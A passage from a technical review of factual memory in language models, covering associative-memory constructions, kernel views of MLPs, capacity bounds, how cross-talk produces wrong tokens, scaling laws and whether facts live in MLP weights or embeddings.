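ρ = max over u₁, u₂, … of [ min over i ≠ j of (v_i − v_j) · u_i / (‖u_i‖ ‖v_i − v_j‖) ]

where u_i is the output that the layer gives for answer i. This output does not have to be v_i. If v₁ = (1, 0) and v₂ = (2, 0), an output of v₁ scores 1 for the first answer and 2 for the second, so the wrong one wins. An output of −v₁ scores −1 and −2, and the right one wins. The number of weights needed grows as 1/ρ², so halving ρ makes storage four times as expensive.

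In their experiments, ρ predicted the size of the MLP needed for a fixed number of facts with an R² above 0.97, for both constructed and trained MLPs. Their construction used 5 to 150 times fewer weights than the one by Nichani and colleagues. MLPs trained directly by gradient descent needed about 20 times fewer weights than the construction, or about 4 times fewer when gradient descent also set the weights of the encoder and decoder. So the construction's size seems to depend in the right way on the number of facts and the geometry of the answers, but training produces a more compact arrangement.

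### Rewriting an MLP as a memory

The constructions start from a list of facts and build an MLP. In *MLPs are Hebbians*, Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026) also work in the other direction, starting from an MLP. They prove that any MLP layer can be written in a form similar to a Hebbian memory, which, like W, is a sum of one value-key product per fact.

Let φ(x) be the vector of neuron activations, so that MLP(x) = Bφ(x), where B contains the output weights. Choose example inputs x₁, …, x_F and let y_i = MLP(x_i). Then define

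S = (1/F) Σ_i φ(x_i) φ(x_i)ᵀ

K(x, z) = φ(x)ᵀ S⁻¹ φ(z)

K is a kernel, which is a measure of similarity between two inputs. Multiplying by S⁻¹ is a form of whitening, and corrects for neurons that tend to be active together or more strongly than others. If S has an inverse, then for every input z

MLP(z) = (1/F) Σ_i y_i K(x_i, z)

Since y_i = Bφ(x_i), the average of y_i φ(x_i)ᵀ over the examples is BS. Multiplying this by S⁻¹φ(z) gives Bφ(z), the MLP's output.

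This holds for any MLP, even an untrained one, and for any examples that make S invertible, so it does not identify the facts that a trained layer has learned. It is useful because the analysis of the linear memory still applies, with K(x_j, x_i) replacing k_j · k_i as the overlap between stored examples.

The kernel also shows the cost of storing more facts than there are neurons. With F = m examples, whitening makes the similarity between different examples exactly zero, so there is no cross-talk. With more examples, this is impossible, because a table of F × F similarities computed from m activations has rank at most m. If each example has a similarity of 1 with itself, the root-mean-square similarity between different examples must be at least

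√((F/m − 1)/(F − 1))

Storing 10,000 facts in 1,000 neurons makes some overlap unavoidable, but each pair of facts needs to overlap by only 0.03.

### Signal, cross-talk and the margin

An answer is correct if its decoding margin over every competitor is positive. Garcia and colleagues write the margin of fact i over competitor j as

γ_ij = (v_f(i) − v_j) · v_f(i) K(k_i, k_i) + Σ_{t≠i} (v_f(i) − v_j) · v_f(t) K(k_t, k_i)

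The first term is the signal, which comes from the queried fact itself, and the sum is the cross-talk from all the others.

Suppose the query is about the capital of France, the competitor is "London", and the value vectors for different answers are perpendicular and of length 1. If K(k_i, k_i) = 1, the signal is 1. If the fact about the UK's capital has a kernel similarity of 0.2 to the query, it contributes −0.2 and reduces the margin to 0.8. A fact whose answer is "Rome" doesn't change the margin, however similar its key is, because its value vector is perpendicular to those for "Paris" and "London". Another fact whose answer is "Paris" would increase the margin.

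To see how the margin changes with size, the researchers analyse a gated MLP with random matrices A and G:

MLP(x) = B(Ax ⊙ Gx), with B = Σ_i v_f(i) φ(k_i)ᵀ

After suitable scaling, its kernel approximates (k_j · k_i)², the squared overlap. For random keys and values of length 1, they prove that, with high probability, the smallest margin satisfies

γ_min ≥ 1 − C √(F log F / (md))

where C is a constant. The size of the cross-talk term follows from the same reasoning as for the matrix W. When m is below about d², the kernel similarity between two different keys is typically about 1/√m. The overlap between two values is about 1/√d, and F random contributions of 1/√(md) add up to √(F/(md)). The factor log F covers the worst case among all pairs of facts and competitors. With 1,000 dimensions, 4,000 neurons and 40,000 facts, the typical cross-talk is therefore about 0.1, even though there are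 ten facts per neuron.

Solving for a positive margin gives md proportional to F log F, which matches the counting limit up to a constant factor. This match is for the number of weights, but Garcia and colleagues' proof for weights of limited precision needs an extra logarithmic factor in the total number of bits. They also show that no kernel computed from m neurons can substantially improve on the cross-talk term for random keys and values.

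The researchers built MLPs for random sets of facts and varied the number of facts or neurons. The smallest measured margin followed the prediction closely, with an R² of at least 0.97. They then compared how many weights different MLPs needed to store every fact, using 64, 90 or 128 dimensions and up to d² facts. The construction by Nichani and colleagues needed 10 to 104 times as many weights as the best new one, which in turn needed about 6 to 10 times as many as trained MLPs. The best new construction sets its input weights by solving least-squares problems for the particular facts, while the margin bound applies to the version with random input weights.

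Real keys and values are not random, and Garcia and colleagues account for this with three penalties. One measures how much the keys overlap compared with random keys, and another does the same for the values. The third is large when a query activates the very facts whose answers are easiest to confuse with the right one. If keys for similar countries overlap, for example, it matters whether the vectors for their capitals do too. The number of weights needed is proportional to

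F log F × (key penalty × value penalty × alignment penalty / signal strength)²

Doubling one penalty therefore quadruples the number of weights needed.

To test this, the researchers pulled the keys, the values or both towards a single direction, and the bound again tracked the measured margins, with an R² of at least 0.95. But these MLPs had 512 neurons and only 128 facts, so the test did not cover crowded vectors when facts outnumber neurons.

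They also took 500,000 pairs of inputs and outputs from the middle MLP layer of Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model from Alibaba, and built new MLPs to store samples of these pairs. The margins followed the bound for 4 to 128 pairs. In a separate test with 512 to 16,384 pairs, the number of weights needed to store F pairs grew roughly as F log F. This suggests that the theory also works for the geometry of real activations. However, the pairs came from ordinary text rather than facts, and the experiment did not examine how Qwen's own weights store anything.

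### When the key is not exact

A fact counts as stored if its margin is positive for the exact key. But in a transformer, the MLP gets its input from attention, which may mix in information from other tokens. If this noise can reduce a margin by up to 0.2, a fact with a margin of 0.05 will fail on some prompts, while one with a margin of 0.5 will not.

Garcia and colleagues tested this with sequences that contain one key token surrounded by irrelevant tokens, followed by a query token. The model had to answer with the key's value. They first trained an attention layer to pick out the key, then froze it. Separately, they trained MLPs with 16 to 256 neurons to store 2,048 random facts in 128 dimensions, and inserted each MLP after the attention layer.

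When the MLPs were just wide enough to give the right answer for every exact key, the combined model still made mistakes. It became reliable only at larger widths, when the smallest margin was well above zero. The distribution of margins across keys also predicted the combined model's accuracy. In separate tests, attention noise increased with the number of irrelevant tokens, and adding noise directly to the keys reduced the smallest margin roughly in proportion to the size of the noise.

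The same problem appeared with more natural sentences about books and their authors. An MLP trained with the usual cross-entropy loss identified all the authors when tested alone, but the transformer containing it was only about 90% accurate. Training the MLP to reproduce the full vector for each author instead raised the transformer's accuracy to 99.8%. This MLP stored 16,384 facts with 512 neurons, or 32 per neuron. Gradient descent can therefore find weights that store many more facts than there are neurons and still work inside a transformer.

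Dugan and colleagues found that storing more facts in an MLP can make each one harder to retrieve. They whitened the value vectors to different degrees before training the MLPs. More whitening let an MLP store a larger share of the facts, but a transformer could use a smaller share of the stored facts. The MLPs that were harder to use also tended to be more sensitive to small changes in their input. Capacity measured with exact keys therefore overestimates what a transformer can recall.

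### How much do trained language models store?

The constructions prove that weights can store facts this efficiently, but there is much less theory about whether training finds such weights. Nichani and colleagues show that a single step of gradient descent on a simple loss produces the linear memory W. They also prove that a simplified attention model learns all of its facts, but that proof assumes the token vectors are perpendicular, so training has no overlap to overcome. For full language models, the evidence comes from measuring how much they remember.

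A common test of how much a model can store is to train it on biographies of many invented people. Researchers use how well the model predicts these people's attributes to calculate how many bits of information about them it has learned, then divide by the number of parameters to get its capacity in bits per parameter. In the version used in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025), each person has about 47.6 bits of attributes, not counting the name.

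*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) reports two estimates of how much a language model can store. Allen-Zhu and Li measured about 2 bits per parameter on invented facts. Morris and colleagues estimated about 3.6 bits per parameter for GPT-style models, using a method that separates memorisation from generalisation. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 100 million parameters could store the attributes of about 4 million invented people.

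These numbers rule out one neuron per fact as the main way of storing facts. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, a plain neuron has 8,192 weights. If it stored one fact with 50,000 possible answers, it would hold about 16 bits, or 0.002 bits per weight. At 2 bits per weight, the same neuron would account for about 1,000 such facts. That figure is an average, and the measurements behind it cover the whole model, including attention and embeddings.

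The theory, too, predicts a constant number of bits per parameter. If F facts carry about log F bits each and need a number of parameters proportional to F log F, the number of bits per parameter does not depend on F. But any storage method close to the counting limit would give the same result, so the agreement does not show that language models use the kind of memory that Garcia and colleagues describe.

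Capacity also depends on training and numerical precision. According to *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026), Allen-Zhu and Li found a capacity of 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times during training, but only 1 bit when each fact appeared 100 times. A model may therefore fail to learn a rare fact even if its weights could have stored it. They also found that reducing each weight to 8 bits made almost no difference to capacity, while 4 bits lowered it to about 0.7 bits per parameter.

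## When does overlap between stored facts produce a wrong token?

Cross-talk can turn a margin negative. How often this happens and how much probability the model then gives the wrong token depend on a few quantities we can calculate by hand.

### From margins to probabilities

Suppose the logit of each answer is its score from the memory multiplied by a number s, the logit scale. (This s is a multiplier, unlike the normalisation divisor in the first section.) If γ_j is the correct answer's margin over competitor j, softmax gives

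p(correct) = 1 / (1 + Σ_j exp(−sγ_j))

Each term in the sum is the ratio of one competitor's probability to the correct answer's. At s = 20, a competitor that leads by 0.3 contributes exp(6), so it is about 400 times as likely as the correct answer. At s = 2, it is only 1.8 times as likely, and with no other competitors, sampling would still give the right answer 35% of the time. Greedy decoding picks a wrong token whenever the smallest margin is negative, so it makes the same error at both scales. The scale only changes how much probability that token gets.

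When there are many competitors, a small scale s can make a wrong token likely even if the correct answer ranks first. If 9,999 competitors all trail the correct answer by 1 and s = 5, each adds only 0.0067 to the sum, but together they add 67. The correct answer still ranks first, but its probability is only 1.5%. At s = 20, its probability is 99.998%.

Training therefore tends to favour a large scale, even though this makes the remaining errors more confident. Suppose the correct token leads its only serious competitor by 0.5 for 99% of facts and trails it by 0.3 for the other 1%. If the same scale s applied to all of them, the average cross-entropy loss would be lowest at s ≈ 10.3, and the model would give the wrong answers to that 1% a probability of about 96%. Real models can vary the scale from prompt to prompt, for example through entropy neurons, so they need not be this overconfident.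 Still, interference can cause confident errors as easily as low-confidence ones.

### A worked example

This idealised calculation uses the gated MLP with random input weights from the previous section, with d = 256 dimensions, m = 1,024 neurons and F facts, each with its own answer. It assumes that the signal is exactly 1 and that the cross-talk in each margin is Gaussian with variance 2F/(md). The factor of 2 arises because the correct answer's score and the competitor's score each contribute cross-talk with variance F/(md).

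With 5,000 facts, the variance of the cross-talk is 10,000/262,144 ≈ 0.038, so its standard deviation is 0.195. A competitor outscores the correct answer if the cross-talk is below −1, which is 5.1 standard deviations below the mean. The chance of this is about 1.5 in 10 million for each competitor. With 4,999 competitors, an average of about 0.0008 outscore the correct answer per query.

With 10,000 facts, the standard deviation is 0.276, and a competitor needs a deviation of only 3.6 standard deviations to win. Each competitor's chance of winning is now about 1.5 in 10,000, so we expect about 1.5 competitors to win.

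The change is abrupt because Gaussian tails are thin. The chance of a deviation beyond z standard deviations falls roughly as exp(−z²/2), which here is exp(−md/(4F)). Doubling F increases the typical cross-talk by only 41%, but it makes each competitor about 960 times as likely to win. It also doubles the number of competitors, so the expected number of winners rises about 1,900-fold. Ignoring factors that change slowly, the expected number of winners reaches 1 when F log F ≈ md/4, the same form as the capacity law derived earlier.

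The expected number of winners is not the error rate, since a query with 20 winning competitors is still only one wrong answer. Integrating over the noise gives these results:

| Facts | Standard deviation of cross-talk | Expected competitors ahead | Queries answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.20 | 0.0008 | 0.04% |
| 7,500 | 0.24 | 0.11 | 2% |
| 10,000 | 0.28 | 1.5 | 11% |
| 15,000 | 0.34 | 23 | 41% |
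| 20,000 | 0.39 | 105 | 65% |

With 10,000 stored facts, the layer still answers 89% of queries correctly, although an average of 1.5 competitors per query outscore the correct answer. This is because all the margins for a query contain the same noise from the correct answer's score. When that noise makes the score very low, many competitors exceed it at once. When the layer answers incorrectly, an average of about 13 competitors outscore the correct answer.

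A trained layer of this size could probably store many more facts. Ten thousand distinct answers contain about 133,000 bits, and the layer has about 786,000 weights, so it holds only 0.17 bits per weight. The measurements in the previous section suggest that language models can reach about 2 bits. The Gaussian tail may also overestimate how often large overlaps occur. In *Emergent phases of superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) used a similar approximation for features in a small trained network and note that it overestimates the tail. Liu and colleagues had found that overlaps between the most important features in such networks vary less than overlaps between random vectors. This makes large overlaps, which are the most likely to cause errors, rarer.

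### Similar subjects and similar answers

In the idealised layer, all wrong answers are equally likely, so a question about the capital of France might produce a random answer such as a novelist's name. Real subjects and answers resemble one another, which makes some wrong answers much more likely than others.

Let r be the kernel similarity between the queried key and the key of a competitor's own fact. As in the earlier example of Paris and London, that fact reduces the average margin from 1 to 1 − r. If the answers themselves have a dot product of ρ, the signal also shrinks, because part of the correct answer's vector supports the competitor too. With both kinds of similarity, the average margin is

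(1 − r)(1 − ρ)

Similar answers have one compensating effect. Much of the cross-talk changes both scores in the same way, so its variance in the margin falls by a factor of 1 − ρ. For a layer with 5,000 facts, this gives:

| Competitor | Average margin | Standard deviation | Chance that it wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 1.0 | 0.195 | 0.000015% |
| Similar subject (r = 0.6) | 0.4 | 0.195 | 2% |
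| Similar answer (ρ = 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.138 | 0.015% |
| Both | 0.2 | 0.138 | 7% |

When stored facts have similar subjects, the expected error is the true answer to a similar question, such as the birthplace of someone with a similar name. Similar answers are more likely to cause near misses, such as "Lyon" for "Paris". The most likely wrong answer comes from a fact with both a similar subject and a similar answer. For a question about the capital of France, that might be "Brussels", the capital of Belgium.

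Some overlap helps keep the answer in the right category. If the facts about neighbouring countries all push the output towards a direction that capitals share, they raise the scores of "Paris" and "Brussels" equally. The margin between the two stays the same, while their lead over words that are not capitals grows. The remaining errors would then mostly be wrong capitals.

A few crowded subjects can increase the number of weights needed to guarantee that every fact is correct. Garcia and colleagues measure how crowded a key is by adding up its squared kernel similarities to all the other keys. They compare the largest sum with F/m, the number of facts per neuron, which is the typical value for random keys. With 5,000 facts and 1,024 neurons, F/m is 4.9. Ten neighbours with a similarity of 0.6 would add 3.6 to one key's sum, and the guarantee would then require about 1.7 times as many weights.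 The extra weights are needed only for the crowded facts, so a layer without these weights might get those facts wrong and still answer the rest correctly.

### Popular answers and rare facts

The idealised layer also gives every fact its own answer. When several facts share an answer, its score is noisier, as in the linear memory. Unlike in the linear memory, the score is also higher on average, because the kernel approximates a squared overlap, which averages 1/d for random keys. For an answer shared by 100 facts, the average boost on unrelated queries is 100/256 ≈ 0.39. With 5,000 facts in total, such an answer has about a 5% chance of outscoring the correct answer to an unrelated question. This would bias the model towards common answers on questions whose correct answers are rare. A trained layer could learn to correct for the average boost, so this error is possible but not inevitable.

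Facts also differ in how often they occur in the training text. Suppose a rare fact is stored with a weight of 0.3, while the others have a weight of 1. Its signal is 0.3, but the cross-talk is as large as before. With 5,000 facts, about 300 competitors would score higher than its correct answer on average. The same layer would return the common facts almost without error.

Two theoretical models from 2026 support the idea that networks with limited space store rare items least well. Guo and colleagues trained networks to compress and reconstruct artificial features. When the features had unequal frequencies, the frequent ones took up more of the available dimensions and received less cross-talk. In narrow networks, the rarest features had vectors close to zero. If the same happened to a fact, it would have no signal, so the answer would depend entirely on the other facts.

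The other model predicts each token from the previous one through random vectors of limited width. In the formula derived by Enoch and Dohmatob (2026), in *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model*, the limited width costs a context token with frequency p_i a share

ν / (p_i + ν)

of the improvement that an unrestricted model would achieve. The threshold ν falls as the width grows. A token nine times as frequent as ν loses 10%, while a token nine times as rare loses 90%. This formula concerns the squared error of predicted probabilities, so a token with a large loss may still have the right prediction in first place.

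### Noisy queries

The query that attention produces rarely matches a stored key exactly. If the query vector has length 1 and its dot product with the right key is c, the signal in this layer falls to c². At c = 0.9, the signal is 0.81, and with 5,000 facts the expected number of winning competitors rises from 0.0008 to 0.08. At c = 0.8, the expected number is 2.6. A layer with 5,000 facts and these noisy queries therefore performs worse than one with 10,000 facts and exact keys.

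Errors from this source depend on the prompt, so a model with fixed weights might name the right capital in a short question and the wrong one in a long paragraph. The noise can also point towards another stored key. If the query is the key for France plus half the key for Belgium, rescaled to length 1, and the two keys are perpendicular, France gets a similarity of 0.8 and Belgium 0.2. The average margin of "Paris" is then 0.6 over "Brussels" and 0.8 over unrelated competitors, so the most likely wrong answer comes from something the prompt mentions.

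Garcia and colleagues define the attention noise ceiling as the largest distance between a stored key and any query that attention can produce for it. Their guarantee for a complete transformer block holds only if this distance is small enough, and queries must be closer to their keys when the layer stores more facts. This fits their finding that MLPs with barely positive margins failed inside a transformer.

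### Superposition and scaling laws

A language model's loss is the average of −log p over the tokens that actually come next. It usually falls roughly as a power of model size, a pattern known as a neural scaling law. Liu and colleagues proposed that overlap between vectors causes much of this pattern.

The researchers used a version of the toy network by Elhage and colleagues, with 1,000 features in 10 to 100 dimensions. The frequency of feature i was proportional to i^(−α), so a few features dominated when α was large. The researchers controlled how many features shared the space by changing the weight decay, a setting that usually shrinks weights during training.

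With strong weight decay, the network stored only the most frequent features. Liu and colleagues call this weak superposition. In the extreme case, a network of width d stores d features without overlap, and the loss comes from the total frequency of the features it drops. For α above 1, this total falls as d^(−(α−1)). At α = 1.5, doubling the width would reduce the loss by about 29%.

In strong superposition, the network represents all or most of the features with overlapping vectors. The squared error then depends on the squared overlap, which averages about 1/d for vectors spread evenly in all directions, where d is the network's width. When feature frequencies were fairly even, the loss was roughly proportional to 1/d, so doubling the width about halved it. When they were very uneven, the loss fell faster with width, and the exponent on 1/d rose above 1, to about 2(α − 1).

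Liu and colleagues also measured how the loss changed with width in the four model families whose unembedding vectors they had examined, with models ranging from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. After accounting for the part of the loss that does not depend on model size, they found an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04. From published results on the Chinchilla models, they inferred an exponent of 0.88 ± 0.06. Both exponents are close to the predicted value of 1.

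These results support a link between width and loss, but the measured overlaps were between token vectors in the output layer, not between facts in MLP weights. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* points out that the measurements do not identify what causes the loss to scale throughout the network. Wider models usually also have more layers, so an exponent near 1 could have more than one cause.

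### What follow-up research changed

Guo and colleagues found that the 1/d rule holds only above a critical width. Below it, the network drops some features even if all are equally frequent, and the loss falls more slowly. The critical width grows roughly as E log(n/E), where n is the number of features and E is the average number active at once. With 10,000 features and 50 active, this expression is about 265, though the threshold includes a constant factor. Above the threshold, the loss grows roughly with the square of E, because each active feature interferes with all the others.

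Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, now treat width as one of three sources of loss:

L = c₁/τ^(1/3) + c₂/d + c₃/ℓ + L₀

Here τ measures the amount of training, ℓ is the number of layers and L₀ is the uncertainty in the text itself. The reducible loss is the part that a larger or better-trained model could remove. Under Liu and Gore's formula, if a fixed computing budget is divided optimally, half of the reducible loss comes from limited training, a third from limited width and a sixth from limited depth. Even by this formula, overlap between representations would explain only about a third of the reducible loss. The formula fits data from the Chinchilla and Pythia models, but Liu and Gore say the Pythia evidence is weaker for width and depth than for training time.

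They also describe a rival explanation, in which the power law comes from the data. If a model learns common patterns first and pattern frequencies follow a power law, the loss will follow one too, even without overlap. Frequencies can also matter a lot in Enoch and Dohmatob's formula. For Zipf exponents below 1, widening the model barely helps in the limit of a very large vocabulary, unless the width grows in proportion to the vocabulary. They measured exponents of about 0.94 in two collections of English text, close to the boundary at 1.

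The choice between width and depth complicates this further. Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws*, argue that overlap in a network with a single bottleneck does not directly describe a deep network. They trained small transformers in 152 shapes, with up to 50 million parameters, and estimated that the best depth grows as the 0.46 power of the parameter count. Width would then grow only as about the 0.27 power. In Liu and Gore's formula, both grow as the one-third power. Sun, Yang and colleagues tested only small models with one training recipe, so it is unclear which estimate is right for large models, but enlarging a model may widen it less than Liu and Gore's formula suggests.

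### Lower loss and factual accuracy

Even if overlap explains part of the loss, a lower loss does not necessarily mean fewer factual errors. Suppose a larger model raises the probability of the right answer from 30% to 45% and lowers the probability of a wrong answer from 60% to 50%. The loss on this token falls from 1.20 to 0.80, but greedy decoding still gives the wrong answer. The average loss can also depend mainly on other tokens, because most tokens in ordinary text are not answers to factual questions.

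Width also affects the two kinds of interference differently. In the worked example, doubling the dimensions to 512 and the neurons to 2,048 would quadruple md. With 10,000 facts, the expected number of winning competitors would fall from 1.5 to about two billionths, while the mean squared overlap between output vectors would only halve. The loss can therefore decline smoothly while the model suddenly improves on a particular set of facts.

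That improvement assumes that the number of stored facts stays the same. A wider model can also store facts that were too rare for a smaller one to store. If it learns these during training, the old facts get less of the extra space, and some of the new ones may have margins near zero.

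## Are facts stored in the MLP weights or in the vectors the MLP reads?

In an associative memory, the vector for "France" is only a key. It contains no information about Paris, so the weights have to store the link between the two. Nichani and colleagues proved their capacity results for random, fixed keys of this kind. But training a transformer also changes its token vectors, and could store the facts in them instead. The MLP would then have much less to store, and a shortage of space would cause different errors.

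Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) developed this rival account in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*. In their theory, a subject's vector is a superposition of all the subject's attributes, such as a person's birthplace, occupation and native language, and a small MLP selects the requested attribute.

### One subject and three relations

Suppose Anna was born in Paris, died in London and worked in Rome. Each city gets a code made up of 1s and −1s:

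Paris = (1, 1, −1), London = (1, −1, 1), Rome = (−1, 1, 1)

Anna's vector contains the three codes side by side, followed by a 0:

Anna = (1, 1, −1 | 1, −1, 1 | −1, 1, 1 | 0)

The vector for a relation is zero except in the last entry, which is 1 for place of birth, 2 for place of death and 3 for place of work. An attention layer adds the vectors for the subject and the relation. If the question is where Anna died, the MLP therefore receives Anna's three codes and the number 2.

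The MLP first computes a penalty for each block of the vector. For block ℓ and relation number j, the penalty is

q = 2 ReLU(ℓ − j) + 2 ReLU(j − ℓ)

This is 0 for the block that the question asks for and at least 2 for every other block. Here the penalties are 2, 0 and 2. The MLP then turns each entry z of a block into

ReLU(z − q) − ReLU(−z − q)

If q is 0, the result is z. If q is 2 or more, both terms are 0, because z is either 1 or −1. Adding the three blocks therefore leaves only the code for London. Its dot products with the codes for London, Paris and Rome are 3, −1 and −1, so "London" gets the highest logit.

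None of the MLP's weights depend on Anna. If she had died in Rome, only the middle block of her vector would differ. Adding Ben to the model would require a new vector but no new neurons. The nonlinearity is still essential, for the same reason as in the earlier example of Anna and Ben.

The general version has N subjects and R relations. All relations share one pool of N possible answers, and within a relation every subject has a different answer. Ravfogel and colleagues proved that a one-layer transformer can store all NR facts with

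d = 6R log₂ N + 1

dimensions and an MLP whose width is of order R log N. (This MLP applies two ReLU steps in a row, one more than a standard MLP layer.) So few dimensions are enough because the codes can overlap. With 4,096 possible answers, each code has 72 entries and a dot product of 72 with itself, and it is possible to choose the codes so that no two different ones have a dot product above 54. Doubling the number of subjects adds only six entries per relation.

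The construction moves the facts from the MLP's weights to the embedding table without compressing them. The N subject vectors have about R log N numbers each, or NR log N in total, which grows at the same rate as the counting limit for NR facts. The MLP isn't necessary, because attention can do the selecting with one head per relation.

### What training finds

To see whether training produces this arrangement, Ravfogel and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on random facts about 4,096 subjects, with 2 to 16 relations. In a control group, they froze the subjects' input vectors at their random starting values and trained everything else.

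With learned vectors, 128 dimensions were enough to store all the facts for every number of relations tested, whereas storing 16 relations with frozen vectors took 512. The sizes alone suggest that the learned models stored few of the facts in the MLP. Sixteen relations give 65,536 facts of 12 bits each, or about 786,000 bits. At 128 dimensions, the MLP has about 131,000 weights, so storing all the facts there would take 6 bits per weight, well above the estimates of 2 to 3.6 bits for language models. Storing them in the subject vectors, which contain 524,000 numbers, would take 1.5 bits per number.

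The researchers also varied the number of subjects, N, from 128 to 32,768, with eight relations, and looked for the smallest dimension, d, that gave 95% accuracy. With learned vectors, d grew in proportion to log N, as the theorem predicts. With frozen vectors, d grew roughly in proportion to N when the MLP had a fixed width of 64, and to √N when the width was four times d. The frozen-vector results are what one would expect if the MLP stored the facts. At a fixed width, the number of weights grows in proportion to d, so storing twice as many facts requires twice the dimension. When the width grows with d, the number of weights grows in proportion to d², so d only needs to grow in proportion to √N.

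Ravfogel and colleagues then checked whether the subject vectors contained the attributes. For each relation, they fitted a matrix that mapped subject vectors to answer vectors, and tested it on held-out subjects. These linear readouts were nearly perfect with learned vectors and enough dimensions, but no better than chance with frozen vectors. The near-perfect readouts are strong evidence that the learned vectors contained the attributes, because the facts were random and the held-out answers could not be predicted from those of other subjects.

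The model may not use every attribute that can be read from a subject's representation. To test this, the researchers made the smallest change to the representation that would switch the readout from one attribute to another. The model usually gave the new attribute as its answer, and its answers for other relations mostly stayed the same. The scores somewhat overstate how well the swaps worked, because the researchers tried several versions of each swap and reported the best one for each model size.

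The most direct test of the MLP was to give it new facts. After training, Ravfogel and colleagues froze the whole model except the subject vectors and drew a new random set of facts. For each subject, they solved for the vector from which the existing readouts would recover all the new answers. The solution is generally only a best fit, because there are more equations than entries in the vector. With these vectors and no further training, the model answered many questions about the new facts correctly. The MLP's weights could not have contained facts drawn after training, so the MLP must have learned a general way to select attributes.

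In models trained with frozen vectors, the same procedure gave near-chance accuracy, but training new subject vectors for those models sometimes restored high accuracy. An MLP that has learned to work as a lookup table can therefore still pass on facts from suitable vectors, so only the success without retraining supports the selection account.

### Gating failures and crowding

The construction also predicts how recall fails when there are too few dimensions. A subject's attributes then have to share dimensions, so the MLP may output a mixture. Ravfogel and colleagues expected two kinds of error:

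- In a *gating failure*, the model gives the right subject's answer to a different relation, such as Anna's birthplace when the question is where she died.
- In *crowding*, vectors are too close together. The model may give the answer for a similar subject (subject crowding) or an answer similar to the right one (attribute crowding).

They trained models with too few dimensions to store 16 relations and classified every wrong answer. They counted an error as crowding if the wrong subject or answer was among the ten nearest to the right one.

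| Subject vectors | Dimensions | Accuracy | Gating failures | Subject crowding | Attribute crowding | Median rank of right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | 16 | 3% | 41% | 4.6% | 3.7% | 114 |
| Learned | 24 | 6% | 78% | 3.2% | 2.9% | 36 |
| Learned | 32 | 13% | 81% | 3.0% | 2.7% | 13 |
| Learned | 48 | 59% | 84% | 2.7% | 2.6% | 3 |
| Learned | 64 | 99% | 70% | 3.0% | 1.3% | 2 |
| Frozen | 128 | 7% | 10% | 0.5% | 1.1% | 124 |
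| Frozen | 256 | 55% | 39% | 0.5% | 1.1% | 7 |
| Random wrong answer | – | – | 0.37% | 0.24% | 0.24% | about 2,048 |

The three error columns give shares of the errors, and the median rank also covers errors only. With 24 to 48 learned dimensions, 84% to 89% of errors were of a predicted kind, and 78% to 84% were gating failures. A random wrong answer would be a gating failure 0.37% of the time, because 15 of the 4,095 wrong answers belong to the same subject. The predictions covered only about half of the errors at 16 dimensions, where the model had learned almost nothing, and about three quarters at 64, where few errors remained.

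The probabilities also look like those of a mixture. At 48 dimensions, the model gave the right answer an average probability of 36% and the same subject's other attributes a combined 34%. When it was wrong, the right answer typically ranked third out of 4,096.

At similar accuracy, models with frozen vectors made far fewer gating failures than models with trained vectors. When a little over half of the answers were right, gating failures made up 39% of errors with frozen vectors and 84% with trained ones. When only 6% or 7% of answers were right, the shares were 10% and 78%. The main reason is that a frozen vector for Anna contains none of her attributes, so the MLP has no mixture to separate. Subject crowding was also close to chance, because the frozen vectors are random and have no especially close neighbours.

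Overlapping keys might explain why 39% of the errors in a frozen model are still gating failures, which Ravfogel and colleagues do not explain. Suppose each key is the sum of a subject vector and a relation vector, rescaled to length 1, and all the subject and relation vectors are perpendicular to each other. Two questions that share a subject or a relation then have an overlap of 1/2. The idealised gated MLP of the previous sections squares overlaps, so their kernel similarity is 1/4. Every wrong answer is the right answer for some other subject in the same relation, and that stored fact gives it a score of 1/4. Anna's other attributes get another 1/4 because the keys for those facts contain her subject vector. The right answer's average margin is 0.5 over Anna's 15 other attributes and 0.75 over the roughly 4,080 remaining answers.

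When cross-talk is strong, most errors come from the much larger group of unrelated answers, but as it weakens, the closest competitors account for a larger share. This fits the rise from 10% to 39% as the frozen models became more accurate. A single percentage therefore isn't enough to identify the form of storage. The smallest learned model had nearly the same share of gating failures as the larger frozen one, and the difference between learned and frozen models is clear only when their accuracy is similar.

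Ravfogel and colleagues compare these errors to hallucinations in which a language model confuses one capital city with another, but they leave testing the link in pretrained models to future research. The comparison fits crowding better than gating failures, which were much more common in the experiment. A gating failure on the capital of France would give another attribute of France, such as its currency. Such errors may be rarer in ordinary language, where the word "capital" already helps rule out "euro". In the experiment, every relation had the same possible answers, so the type of answer could not help rule any out. If gating failures occur in pretrained models, they are most likely between relations with the same type of answer, such as places of birth and death.

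### Geometric memory without pressure to form it

Ravfogel and colleagues built on an earlier finding that transformers organise their token vectors when they memorise facts. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025), Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues trained models to memorise which nodes of a graph were connected. In an associative memory, the model's logits would be high only for direct neighbours. In what they call geometric memory, the logits also reflect how close two nodes are over several steps, even if the nodes never appeared together in training.

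Their main test used a graph in which many separate paths lead outwards from one central node. The model learned every connection in both directions. It was also trained on 75% of the paths to name the first node after the centre when given the last node, and was then tested on the rest. If it had stored the connections as a lookup table, it would have had to trace each path back one step at a time, for up to ten steps, without writing out the intermediate steps. Yet accuracy was as high as 100% on graphs of up to 50,000 nodes. The model had placed the vectors for the first and last nodes of each path close together, so it could find the answer in one step.

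The same geometry formed when the models learned only the individual connections, without any path-finding practice. On small graphs, models with frozen vectors and one trainable layer also memorised every connection, so the geometry isn't the only way to store them. In wide models, a lookup table formed after two training steps, while the geometry took about 100. The geometry also doesn't save space on sparse graphs, so neither a lack of capacity nor ease of learning explains why the models form it.

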